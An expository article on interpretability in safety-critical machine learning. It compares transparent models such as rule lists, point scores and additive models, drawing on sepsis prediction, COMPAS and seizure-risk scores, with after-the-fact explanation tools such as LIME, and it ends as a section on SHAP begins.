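# Interpretability of machine learning models in safety-critical decisions: transparent models, explanations added afterwards, and explanations by example

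## What it means to understand a model, and why it might matter for safety

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand. Research on interpretability is also often called explainable AI, or XAI. It matters most when a model informs a decision that can hurt someone, such as a medical diagnosis, a loan decision, a parole ruling or a change in an aircraft's course. Researchers disagree about what it means to understand a model and whether such decisions require it, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

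### One score and four people who might question it

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, sells a model that looks for it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gives each emergency or admitted patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and that 731 hospitals used its second version by August 2025. A score above the hospital's chosen threshold triggers an alert.

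The doctor who receives the alert has little time and good reason to doubt it. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have had to handle roughly 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising within the next 12 hours. So the doctor wants to know what raised this patient's score and whether the care team already knew about it. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a colleague already suspected an infection.

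A developer is more interested in which inputs generally drive the scores and whether those inputs will behave the same way in another hospital. Epic reported a 0.76 to 0.83 chance that the first version of its model would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where a coin toss would give 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent tests and found a figure of 0.65, and someone has to find out why it was lower.

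A safety assessor wants reason to believe that the model will not fail in untested circumstances. The second version is more accurate, but the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one of the four health systems and 37 in another, so the same score can be alarming in one hospital and unremarkable in another. The patient may want to dispute the decision. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that an explanation is useful for this only if it makes claims that someone could show to be false, and if the decision can be changed when they are.

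The doctor and the patient are asking for a local explanation, which explains one prediction. The developer and the assessor need a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Using one in place of the other is risky. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argued that most methods then available were at best reliable locally and misleading globally.

### From a five-line score to a deep network

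A model of this kind is a formula that turns features, meaning inputs such as age or pulse, into a prediction. In training, a developer supplies past cases with known outcomes, and a procedure adjusts the numbers in the formula until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how one hospital group trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 past visits, with features that included laboratory values, diagnoses, medication and nurses' assessments. Because the procedure only improves fit, it will also use a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use.

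Some formulas are short enough for a doctor to work out in their head. CURB-65, a score for the risk of death from pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, 30 or more breaths a minute, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A version without the blood test still separates patients well by risk. In *New perspectives on community-acquired pneumonia in 388 406 patients*, 2.4% of those with no points died in hospital, compared with 13.4% of those with one or two points and 34.4% of those who had three or four points or were on a ventilator from admission. The longer Pneumonia Severity Index, which *Real-World Experience of Ceftobiprole for Community- and Hospital-Acquired Pneumonia* lists beside CURB-65, uses twenty items, which few people would try to add up in their heads.

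Beyond hand-made scores, the formulas grow in a fairly regular way. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the features.

- A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results: b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ. Epic's first version was a logistic regression, which turns such a sum into a probability.
- An additive model replaces each weight with a curve: f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ). Anyone can plot the curves and look at them one by one.
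- Boosted trees, the method of Epic's second version, add up many small decision trees: T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + Tₘ(x). Each tree is a set of yes-or-no questions, and training fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. One tree can ask about several features, so the effect of a fast pulse may now depend on age, temperature and much else.
- A deep neural network passes the features through layer upon layer of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. The quantities in the middle layers come with no names attached.

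*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, such as a model whose prediction must rise whenever a certain feature rises. A constraint like that guarantees one fact about a large model but doesn't make the rest of it easier to understand.

Rudin also separates two kinds of black box: functions too complicated for any human to understand, and functions that their owners keep secret. Epic's two versions illustrate the difference. The first was a weighted sum that the company kept secret, and publishing the weights would have made it much easier to understand. The second would be hard to follow even if Epic published every tree. Secrecy is also a matter of degree. According to Dutta and colleagues, the full account of how Epic developed the second version is available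 to the company's customers, so hospitals that use it can read the account but patients cannot.

### Three senses of transparency

Calling a simple model transparent is imprecise, because Lipton showed that the word covers at least three properties, and that a model can have one without the others.

Lipton calls the strictest form of transparency simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. Whether a model meets this standard depends more on its size than its type. A linear model with thousands of features fails, as does an unwieldy list of simple rules, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than either. A large decision tree is harder to classify. It may have thousands of branches but use only ten questions for any one patient, so a person can follow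 a single prediction without understanding the whole tree.

A model is decomposable if each of its parts has a plain meaning. A branch in a decision tree, for example, might be labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives additive models, which have one curve per feature, as a good example. But a part with a plain meaning can still mislead. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who read that weight as the effect of the vaccine would be badly wrong in at least one of the two models.

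The remaining sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a single best solution, even for data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks. This matters in practice because each hospital in the study by Wong and colleagues adjusted the sepsis model to its own records before switching it on. Before that adjustment, the finished model did not exist, so the hospitals could check only the procedure.

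Later writers have used these terms more loosely. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses algorithmic transparency to mean understanding how the model produces an output. A nearest-neighbour model qualifies because it just finds the most similar past case and copies its label. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested, so that any model a person can simulate also has meaningful parts and a transparent algorithm. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions. Anyone can compute a short sum of three anonymous variables without knowing what they stand for, so a model can be simulatable without having meaningful parts. It can also lack a transparent algorithm, as when a haphazard search turns up a short formula that it would never find again. A "transparent model" in the ordinary sense is one whose whole calculation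 a person can read and follow. This is closest to simulatability, and it is weaker evidence of the other two properties than people tend to assume.

### When a model needs to be understood

None of this establishes that anyone has to understand a given model. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's criterion, people need interpretability when the problem is incomplete, meaning that they cannot fully write down what they want from the system or fully test whether they are getting it. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they cannot do that for a harm missing from the specification or a scenario missing from the tests.

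They exempt systems whose mistakes have no serious consequences. They also exempt systems that people trust despite their imperfections, because the problem has been studied so well and the system checked so thoroughly in real use. Their examples are ad servers, the sorting of mail by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance.

The last example, aircraft collision avoidance, has very high stakes. But the goal is easy to state (keep the two aircraft apart), and engineers can describe an encounter with a few quantities such as position, speed and rate of climb. On this criterion, high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation. However, Doshi-Velez and Kim do not say how much study makes a problem "sufficiently well-studied", and they hold that complex systems are almost never completely testable. A new collision avoidance system built on a large neural network might not qualify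 for the exemption that applied to earlier systems.

The sepsis model, by contrast, predicts a condition for which doctors have no single agreed definition that a computer can apply. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of the model silently on 198,494 hospital visits and compared the same scores for the same patients with three common definitions of sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits under the definition that researchers favour, 1.2% under the one behind US hospital quality reports, and 2.0% under the one for public health surveillance. The model's accuracy on the scale above was 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85 respectively.

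A worse problem is that the researchers' definition, on which Epic's second version is trained, counts a patient as infected only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who are surely among those a warning system should find. Accuracy figures calculated from these labels cannot reveal this omission. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this a mismatched objective, where the system optimises a stand-in for the real goal. Lipton likewise traces most of the demand for interpretability to the difference between what training measures and what people care about.

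Still, the criterion identifies a need but doesn't show that explanations meet it. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanation one of several ways to make such gaps visible. For an Epic model that varied from site to site, Wong and colleagues recommended that every hospital test it on its own patients, silence repeat alerts and plan for false alerts, but they did not ask Epic to explain the scores.

### How four positions formed

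Readable models are older than machine learning. Rudin traces hand-made scoring systems back to 1928, when the Burgess model used points to predict parole violations, and hand-written logical models to the expert systems of the 1970s. One of those, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections and could list the rules that had led to its conclusion. Explanation took little extra work because people had written the rules. It became harder once training produced the formula, and in the 1990s researchers were already trying to extract rules from neural networks.

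The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but became popular through a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) dates the programme's launch to 2016, while *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023) dates it to 2017. DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain but still predicted well, and explanations that served users as well as developers. Its three strategies were to make deep networks explain themselves, build interpretable models, and infer explanations from black boxes. But *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) found that most of the work went into local explanations of already trained deep networks. Participants recall in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental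 Models* (2021) that it was hard even to find reasonable measures of whether an explanation had helped.

The best-known tools for explaining predictions date from 2016 and 2017. In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME, which fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the black box on cases similar to the one being explained. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, which gives each feature a number for its share in one prediction, called a feature attribution. Both have model-agnostic versions, which need only a model's inputs and outputs. Also in 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which show a slightly altered case that would have received a different answer.

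Four positions have come out of this history:

1. Rudin holds that high-stakes decisions should rest on transparent models wherever possible, and says she has yet to meet one that needed a black box.
2. Ribeiro, Lundberg and their co-authors work from the view that developers may choose whatever model predicts best and add an after-the-fact explanation, produced by a separate procedure once training is over.
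3. Others prefer example-based explanations, which show cases instead of weights or rules; Rich Caruana and colleagues suggested in 1999 that a network's prediction should come with the past cases it treats as most similar, and Wachter's counterfactuals belong here too.
4. The philosopher Alex John London, writing about medicine, would put careful evidence that a system is accurate and does good ahead of any account of how it works.

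The dispute is partly about facts and partly about duties. Rudin denies that readable models must predict less well than black boxes, at least on tables of meaningful features. If she is right, the main reason for accepting black boxes disappears. Her opponents' tools are useful only to the extent that they are faithful, meaning that their explanations match what the model actually computes. Even faithful explanations may not improve decisions, since a persuasive one could encourage overreliance, which is following a model's advice when it is wrong. It is also unclear whether people who read a transparent model or an explanation will spot a dangerous shortcut before it does harm. The questions about duties are what the law requires a lender or a hospital to tell the person affected, and what belongs in a safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably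 safe for a stated use.

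## The case for using only models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and replace them with models people can read. She notes that an explanation added afterwards is usually a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the black box on every possible case, nobody would need the black box, because people could use the readable imitation instead. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must differ from it in some cases. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and a judge can't tell whether the defendant in front of her is one of them.

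A surrogate model can also match another model's predictions while relying on different variables. In US crime data, race correlates with age and criminal record, so a surrogate that uses race can closely reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and record. Rudin thinks this happened with COMPAS, a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its owner keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race even after allowing for age and record. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed the score and found that it followed a curve in age, whereas ProPublica had assumed a straight line. After subtracting the curve, they no longer needed race to account for the scores.

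This argument works best against surrogate models. A counterfactual explanation such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of a black box without imitating the rest of it. Rudin's practical objection to such explanations is that several different changes would usually have secured the loan, and the lender doesn't know whether this applicant would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job.

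### Missing facts and mistyped forms

Every score leaves something out, and whoever uses it has to account for what is missing. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, so the judge has to combine that with the score herself, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that a judge who can see how many points a long record adds can decide how many to take off for a drug treatment programme. If she sees only the total, she can either ignore it and rely on her own unexplained judgment, or follow it and let a supposedly advisory score become the decision. A feature attribution would also give her some sense of how much each factor counts, but only if its numbers match what the model computes.

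Rudin also argues that complicated inputs make mistakes more likely. By her count, COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which staff enter through a survey. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

The company, equivant, disputes the count. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study, it says that the risk score has six inputs and that most of the survey assesses people's needs rather than their risk. Rudin, Wang and Coker accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of 137 variables. On the same assumptions, 23% of forms would have an error in at least one of 26 entries, and 6% in at least one of six. The six inputs may require more than six entries, since some inputs to COMPAS are subscales that add up several answers. Still, the 73% figure covers the whole survey,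 and an error in an answer that the score doesn't use can't change the score.

Publishing a formula doesn't prevent mistakes in calculating a score, but it lets a defendant redo the calculation. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) notes that officials have miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a fully open score with nine factors, in serious criminal trials. By contrast, people in Wisconsin with a COMPAS score in their court report receive a notice that the method is a trade secret.

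### Two proposals for lawmakers

The case for readable models is stronger if they also predict well, and Rudin argues that they usually do on tables of meaningful features. Her reason is that a limited amount of data usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and the more of these there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple.

She therefore suggests putting the burden on whoever sells the black box. Her stronger proposal is to ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Selling one anyway could count as false advertising. Since a published model earns no licence fees, she suggests paying its creators a lump sum. She concedes that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies out of areas where machine learning would help.

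Rudin's weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods perform on the same task. This seems more workable than a ban, which would require someone to decide what counts as equal accuracy. A difference that is just noise among a few thousand defendants might be real and harmful in a national screening programme. Mandatory reporting would produce the figures needed to make that decision. A seller could put little effort into the interpretable model, although Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this.

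### Rule lists, and a comparison with COMPAS

Both proposals assume that developers can build accurate models of this kind, which is harder than it looks. A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that fits a case determines the prediction. Older methods build such models greedily, adding whichever condition helps most at each step, and Rudin says they may end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough.

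CORELS, the program that Angelino and colleagues wrote, looks instead for the best list of all. It minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule must correct at least 1% of the training cases to earn its place. For re-arrest the researchers set λ at 0.005, or five more correct predictions per thousand people. One of the resulting lists predicts whether police will arrest someone again within two years:

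1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The difficulty is the number of possible rule lists. With 122 conditions to choose from, as in their main comparison, there are about 1.8 million ways to order three of them and nearly 25 billion ways to order five. CORELS avoids checking them all by using the fact that once the opening rules have caught a case, no later rule can change its prediction, so any mistakes those rules make are permanent. The program adds those mistakes to the penalty for the rules so far. If the sum is already worse than the score of the best complete list it has found, it discards every list that begins with those rules. Rudin reports that this took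 under a minute on the re-arrest data.

When CORELS finishes, it certifies that no better list for the training data can be built from the conditions it was given. People chose those conditions; for example, the researchers replaced ProPublica's age bands with finer ones for young adults.

They then compared the lists with COMPAS on ProPublica's records from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they counted 5 or more as a prediction of re-arrest. Over ten rounds of testing on people whose records were left out of training, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by nearly two percentage points from round to round, so the half-point gap is too small to show that either was more accurate. CORELS had the advantage of learning from the same county's records.

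The two also made similar errors by race. Among people whom police did not arrest again, both wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. The lists did not use race, and no optimal list included it even when the researchers allowed it as a condition. Black defendants in the data were younger on average than white defendants and had more past crimes (4.4 compared with 2.6), and these differences are enough to produce the pattern. It is still an open question whether such a list is fair, but people can at least read its rules and argue about them.

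Neither method deserves much confidence, since each makes wrong predictions for about a third of people. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) adds that data sets like ProPublica's can contain many measurement biases and errors, so good performance on one is weak evidence of good performance in a courtroom. Rudin, Wang and Coker say they don't recommend using the CORELS list. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that the secret formula and the long survey did not improve accuracy on these data.

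It also shows that simple models can be unstable, since the ten rounds produced slightly different lists. The list above predicts arrest for a 23-year-old with two prior offences, but the most common version does not, because its second rule stops at age 22. Rudin regards this instability as an advantage because experts can choose, among equally accurate models, the one that makes most sense to them, though to the 23-year-old the result would seem more like luck.

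### Point scores, and one patient's risk of a seizure

Doctors often want a probability, but a rule list gives only a yes or a no. Hand-made point scores like CURB-65 provide a probability, but they are hard to make well. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables to make one. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is quicker, but the resulting score tends to be inaccurate.

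RiskSLIM, a program by Berk Ustun and Rudin, searches for the whole numbers directly. Write xᵢⱼ for feature j of patient i, bⱼ for the points that feature earns, and yᵢ for the outcome, which is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The program minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(b₁xᵢ₁ + … + bₚxᵢₚ))) + λ × (number of features with non-zero points)

where each bⱼ must be a whole number from −10 to 10. The first part, the logistic loss, is close to zero when the model gives a high probability to what really happened and large when it is confident and wrong. The second part is the same kind of price as in CORELS, charged per feature instead of per rule. Ten features already allow 21¹⁰ combinations, or about 17 trillion, but according to Rudin the newer methods find the best or nearly the best within minutes for a moderate number of features.

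This work led to 2HELPS2B, a score that hospitals can use to estimate the probability that a patient will have seizures. Critically ill patients can have seizures that only an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, will show. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) presented the score in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*. It uses five EEG findings and one fact from the patient's history. It could be applied, for example, to a patient who has had a seizure before and whose EEG shows discharges on one side of the brain, repeating more than twice a second.

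| Finding | Points if present | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brief potentially ictal rhythmic discharges (BIRDs), which are short bursts of fast rhythmic activity | 2 | 0 |
| Repeating discharges or slow rhythmic waves, mainly on one side | 1 | 1 |
| Any repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 | 1 |
| "Plus" features, meaning extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 | 0 |
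| Isolated epilepsy-like discharges | 1 | 0 |
| Past seizure | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **3** |

*BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring*, a review of one of these findings, gives the seizure risk for each total: 5% with no points, 12% with one, 27% with two, 50% with three, 73% with four, 88% with five, and over 95% with six or seven. This patient has three points and therefore a 50% risk, which a burst of BIRDs would raise to 88%.

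The percentages fit a single formula, 1/(1 + e^(3 − score)), in which each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. This makes Rudin's argument about outside information more concrete. For example, a doctor may know that a patient with an estimated risk of 50% has a brain infection, which the score doesn't cover. If she thinks the infection is about as worrying as a past seizure, she can add a point, which raises the estimate to 73%. The added point is still a guess, but she and her colleagues can see how much it changes the estimate.

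The score performs reasonably well. The Hospitalist reported a ranking accuracy of 0.82, on the scale used earlier for the sepsis models, and predicted risks that differ from actual ones by 2.7 percentage points on average. The score also helps clinicians decide how long to record. Long recordings are costly and uncomfortable and can keep the equipment from other patients, according to *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*. In a validation study, Struck (2020) found that one hour of recording was enough to bring the remaining risk below 5% for patients with a score of 0, while patients with a score of 1 needed 12 hours and those with a score of 2 or more needed 24.

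Anyone can add up the points, but not everyone can tell which points to give. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* defines BIRDs as at least six regular waves, faster than 4 per second and lasting from half a second to just under ten seconds. Spotting them takes a trained reader. Since Struck and colleagues built the score, specialists have also divided BIRDs into definite and possible ones. A readable formula therefore shifts some of the difficulty to determining its inputs. A patient's family could check the sum but couldn't challenge the two points for BIRDs, which matter most.

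### Curves that add up

Point scores mostly treat features as present or absent, which suits a past seizure better than age or pulse. A generalised additive model instead gives each feature a curve. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) describes the classic way to fit one, which is to build each curve from smooth pieces and penalise bending. The developer chooses how heavy the penalty is.

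A doctor can calculate a prediction by reading the height of each curve at the patient's value and adding the heights. Suppose the sum starts at −3, an age of 80 adds 0.9, a pulse of 120 adds 0.6 and a normal temperature subtracts 0.2. The total is −1.7, which the logistic formula converts to a risk of about 15%. Every patient with a pulse of 120 gets the same 0.6, so the pulse curve shows the doctor exactly how the model uses pulse.

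An explainable boosting machine builds its curves from boosted trees, the method used in Epic's second sepsis model, except that each tree can use only one feature. All the trees that use pulse add up to one curve for pulse, with a step wherever a tree splits. Developers can also allow a few trees that use two features, and plot the result as a coloured map.

Additive models have a good record on tabular data. One from Rudin's group won a prize in a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations, and Caruana's pneumonia model is the usual example of doctors finding a dangerous pattern by reading a model. Additive models become harder to read when features interact. If a model includes a term for age and pulse together, the pulse curve alone no longer gives the effect of pulse. Zapata Gonzalez lists interactions among the main limits of the method.

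### Models that are only partly readable

Some models that are too complex to read can still offer part of the benefit of a readable model, such as a rule list or a set of curves. With a monotonic constraint, a lender can require that an extra missed payment never lowers an applicant's estimated risk, however many trees the model contains. This prevents one kind of absurd result, and an applicant could hold the lender to that requirement, but the rest of the model stays opaque.

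In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network turns the raw input into quantities with familiar names, and a simpler formula computes the answer from those quantities alone. For a knee X-ray, the network might estimate how narrow the joint is and whether there are bone spurs, and the formula would use those estimates to grade the arthritis. A radiologist who disagrees about the spurs can correct that estimate and see how the grade changes. However, the step from the image to the named quantities is as opaque as in any other neural network. Developers also need training images labelled for every concept, and a number labelled "bone spurs" may still reflect other features of the image that help predict the grade.

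In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) side with Rudin but admit that simple scores and rules may be too inaccurate for complex medical data. The alternatives they list include concept bottlenecks, networks that compute one curve per feature, and networks that compare a case with typical examples, a method that Rudin's group has developed for images. Rudin too wants a broad definition of interpretability that each field can adapt. A broad definition makes it more plausible that an interpretable model always exists, but it also weakens her proposed ban. If a concept bottleneck counts as interpretable, a hospital could comply with the ban even if nobody there could follow how the model gets from the X-ray to the answer.

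### When a readable model grows too long

A model can be fully transparent and still too complex for people to understand. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) trained a model to predict loan default and got a single equation that multiplies together 42 features, each raised to its own power. Hardly anyone could use it. Rudin herself cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

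One of her replies is that the model can be long if each explanation is short. A lender might refuse loans under any of several hundred conditions, such as "a recent missed payment and a high share of late accounts". An applicant who meets one of them needs to see only that one, and it is the true and complete reason for the refusal. This works well for the applicant but is much less useful to a safety assessor, who needs to know what all the conditions do together.

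Lumadjeng and colleagues try to shorten the model itself. Taking logarithms turns their product of powers into a weighted sum. They drop features with powers near zero, which contribute little, and then simplify the rest. In one of their illustrations, the risk of default on a credit card rises with use of the credit limit (power 1.4) and falls with months in work (−0.9) and age (−0.4). They replace each feature with a yes-or-no condition, split at the median, and scale the powers so that the largest earns 5 points. High credit use then earns 5 points, a short time in work earns 3, and being young earns 1. An older applicant with high credit use and a short time in work scores 8, above the example's threshold of 6. A cruder version counts how many conditions apply.

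Across four financial data sets, dropping weak features barely reduced predictive performance. After further simplification, a short rule could still predict well even when it no longer agreed with the original equation. A lender therefore has to use the short rule to make its decisions. If it decides with the long equation and shows customers the short rule, the short rule becomes an after-the-fact explanation, with the fault that Rudin objects to. Finance professionals and AI researchers judged the simpler forms easier to read, but this does not show that they understood them better.

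The short version of the loan model has seven features and predicts default when, among other things, the total interest received and the time since the last payment are high. A reader can see that these figures exist only once a loan is running, so a bank might use the model to monitor existing loans but could not use it to decide on new applications. This limitation would be much easier to miss among 42 features.

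### Reading a model as if it gave causes

People can misread even a readable model, for example by mistaking its rules for statements about causes. The CORELS list predicts arrest for people with more than three prior offences, but that doesn't mean clearing someone's record would make them less likely to offend. Angelino and colleagues warn that nobody should base policy on their lists, because the lists make predictions without describing causes or accounting for how serious different errors are.

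Zapata Gonzalez shows how the mistake arises. Suppose a feature A affects the outcome partly by changing another feature, Z. Someone who wants to know what would happen if A changed might alter A in the formula and leave Z alone. The result will be wrong, because in reality Z would have changed too. He proposes drawing a diagram of what causes what, fitting a readable model to each variable from its direct causes, and passing any change through all the models. He accepts that nobody can fully confirm such a diagram in practice.

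Rudin agrees that a feature's importance in a predictive model does not show whether it causes the outcome. Black boxes have the same limitation, so this is no reason to prefer them. But a printed rule needs a warning about this beside it, because readers are more likely to infer causes from three plain lines about age and past offences than from a score alone.

### Secrecy pays

Rudin considers money the hardest obstacle, and the one she cannot see a way around without new policy. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could calculate the predictions themselves. COMPAS appears to be simple enough for people to read if its owner published it. Secrecy can also make models worse, because rivals can work out a very simple formula from its outputs, so a company has a reason to add complexity.

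The people who profit from a model also tend not to suffer from its errors. During the California wildfires of 2018, BreezoMeter, a company whose air quality figures Google displayed, rated the air ideal for outdoor activity while other sources rated it dangerous and residents were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. Rudin concedes that BreezoMeter might never have built its model if it had been required to publish it.

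Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin answers that a good score should be safe to game, because someone who raises their credit score should have become a better borrower. This holds only where the features cause the outcome. If a feature is only correlated with good borrowing, an applicant can change it and remain just as risky. Not knowing which features are causes therefore weakens her reply.

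A company can still earn income from a model it makes public. Northpointe (now equivant), the company behind COMPAS, defended its trade secret in court for years. By 2020, according to Rudin and colleagues, it was trying to make the model public under a patent, which would let people read the formula while the company kept the right to charge for its use.

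## The case for explaining any model from its inputs and outputs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that developers should use whatever model predicts best and explain it afterwards with a separate tool that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Their main examples are text and images. To judge whether a sentence is favourable, a model must handle a huge vocabulary and words like "not" that reverse the meaning of nearby words. The researchers doubt that a short list of rules could do this accurately. The best models may also turn each word into a long string of numbers, so even a simple formula over those numbers would mean nothing to a reader, but a separate tool can still give its explanation in words.

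Ribeiro and his co-authors also want developers to be free to replace a model. When Epic moved its sepsis model from a weighted sum to boosted trees, anyone who had learned to read the weights would have had to learn a new method. A doctor who saw a bar chart from a model-agnostic explainer could have kept using the same kind of chart. A hospital can also use the same tool to compare its current model with several candidates, whatever their type. The tool can produce long explanations for one audience and short ones for another. They mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050.

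In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the similar premise that the most accurate models for large modern data sets are often hard even for experts to interpret. They agree with Rudin that a simple model is its own best explanation. Ribeiro and his co-authors concede more, accepting that law or ethics may require exact explanations in some fields, which could rule out black boxes, and that readable models can be just as accurate when they use a few carefully chosen features. Rudin's claims are mostly about tables of meaningful features, so the two sides disagree more about loans, parole and hospital records than about images.

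Rudin objected that an imitation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. LIME partly avoids this problem because it only has to imitate the model close to one case.

### LIME: a small model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the method. To explain one prediction, LIME does the following:

1. It breaks the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a sentence or patches of similar pixels in an image.
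2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off. It deletes words, for example, or greys out patches.
3. It runs the black box on every copy and records the answers.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a small linear model to the answers. The weights of that linear model are the explanation.

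Write f for the black box, g for the small model, x for the case and πₓ for closeness to it. LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω is a price for complexity. For linear explanations, L is

Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies. z is a copy in the form the black box takes, z′ is the same copy written as a list of parts switched on or off, D is the distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite if it uses more. The objective has the same form as the one in CORELS, but LIME measures disagreement with the black box instead of with what really happened. A good LIME explanation of a bad model will therefore describe the model's bad reasoning accurately.

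Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs can reveal that it relies on the wrong evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of posts it had not seen. They used LIME, a method of this kind, to show that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure would probably have trusted the classifier.

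A linear explanation can also leave out what matters. A neural network rated the sentence "This is not bad" as positive, and LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad". Only the combination of the two words is positive, which a weighted sum cannot express. The choice of parts creates similar gaps. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no selection of patches will explain why. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the small model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

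Because LIME draws its copies at random, a second run may give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. LIME also switches features off separately even when they are correlated, so some copies describe cases that never occur, such as a patient on a ventilator with no breathing trouble. The black box was not trained on such patients, but its predictions for them still affect the explanation.

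### SHAP: sharing out a prediction

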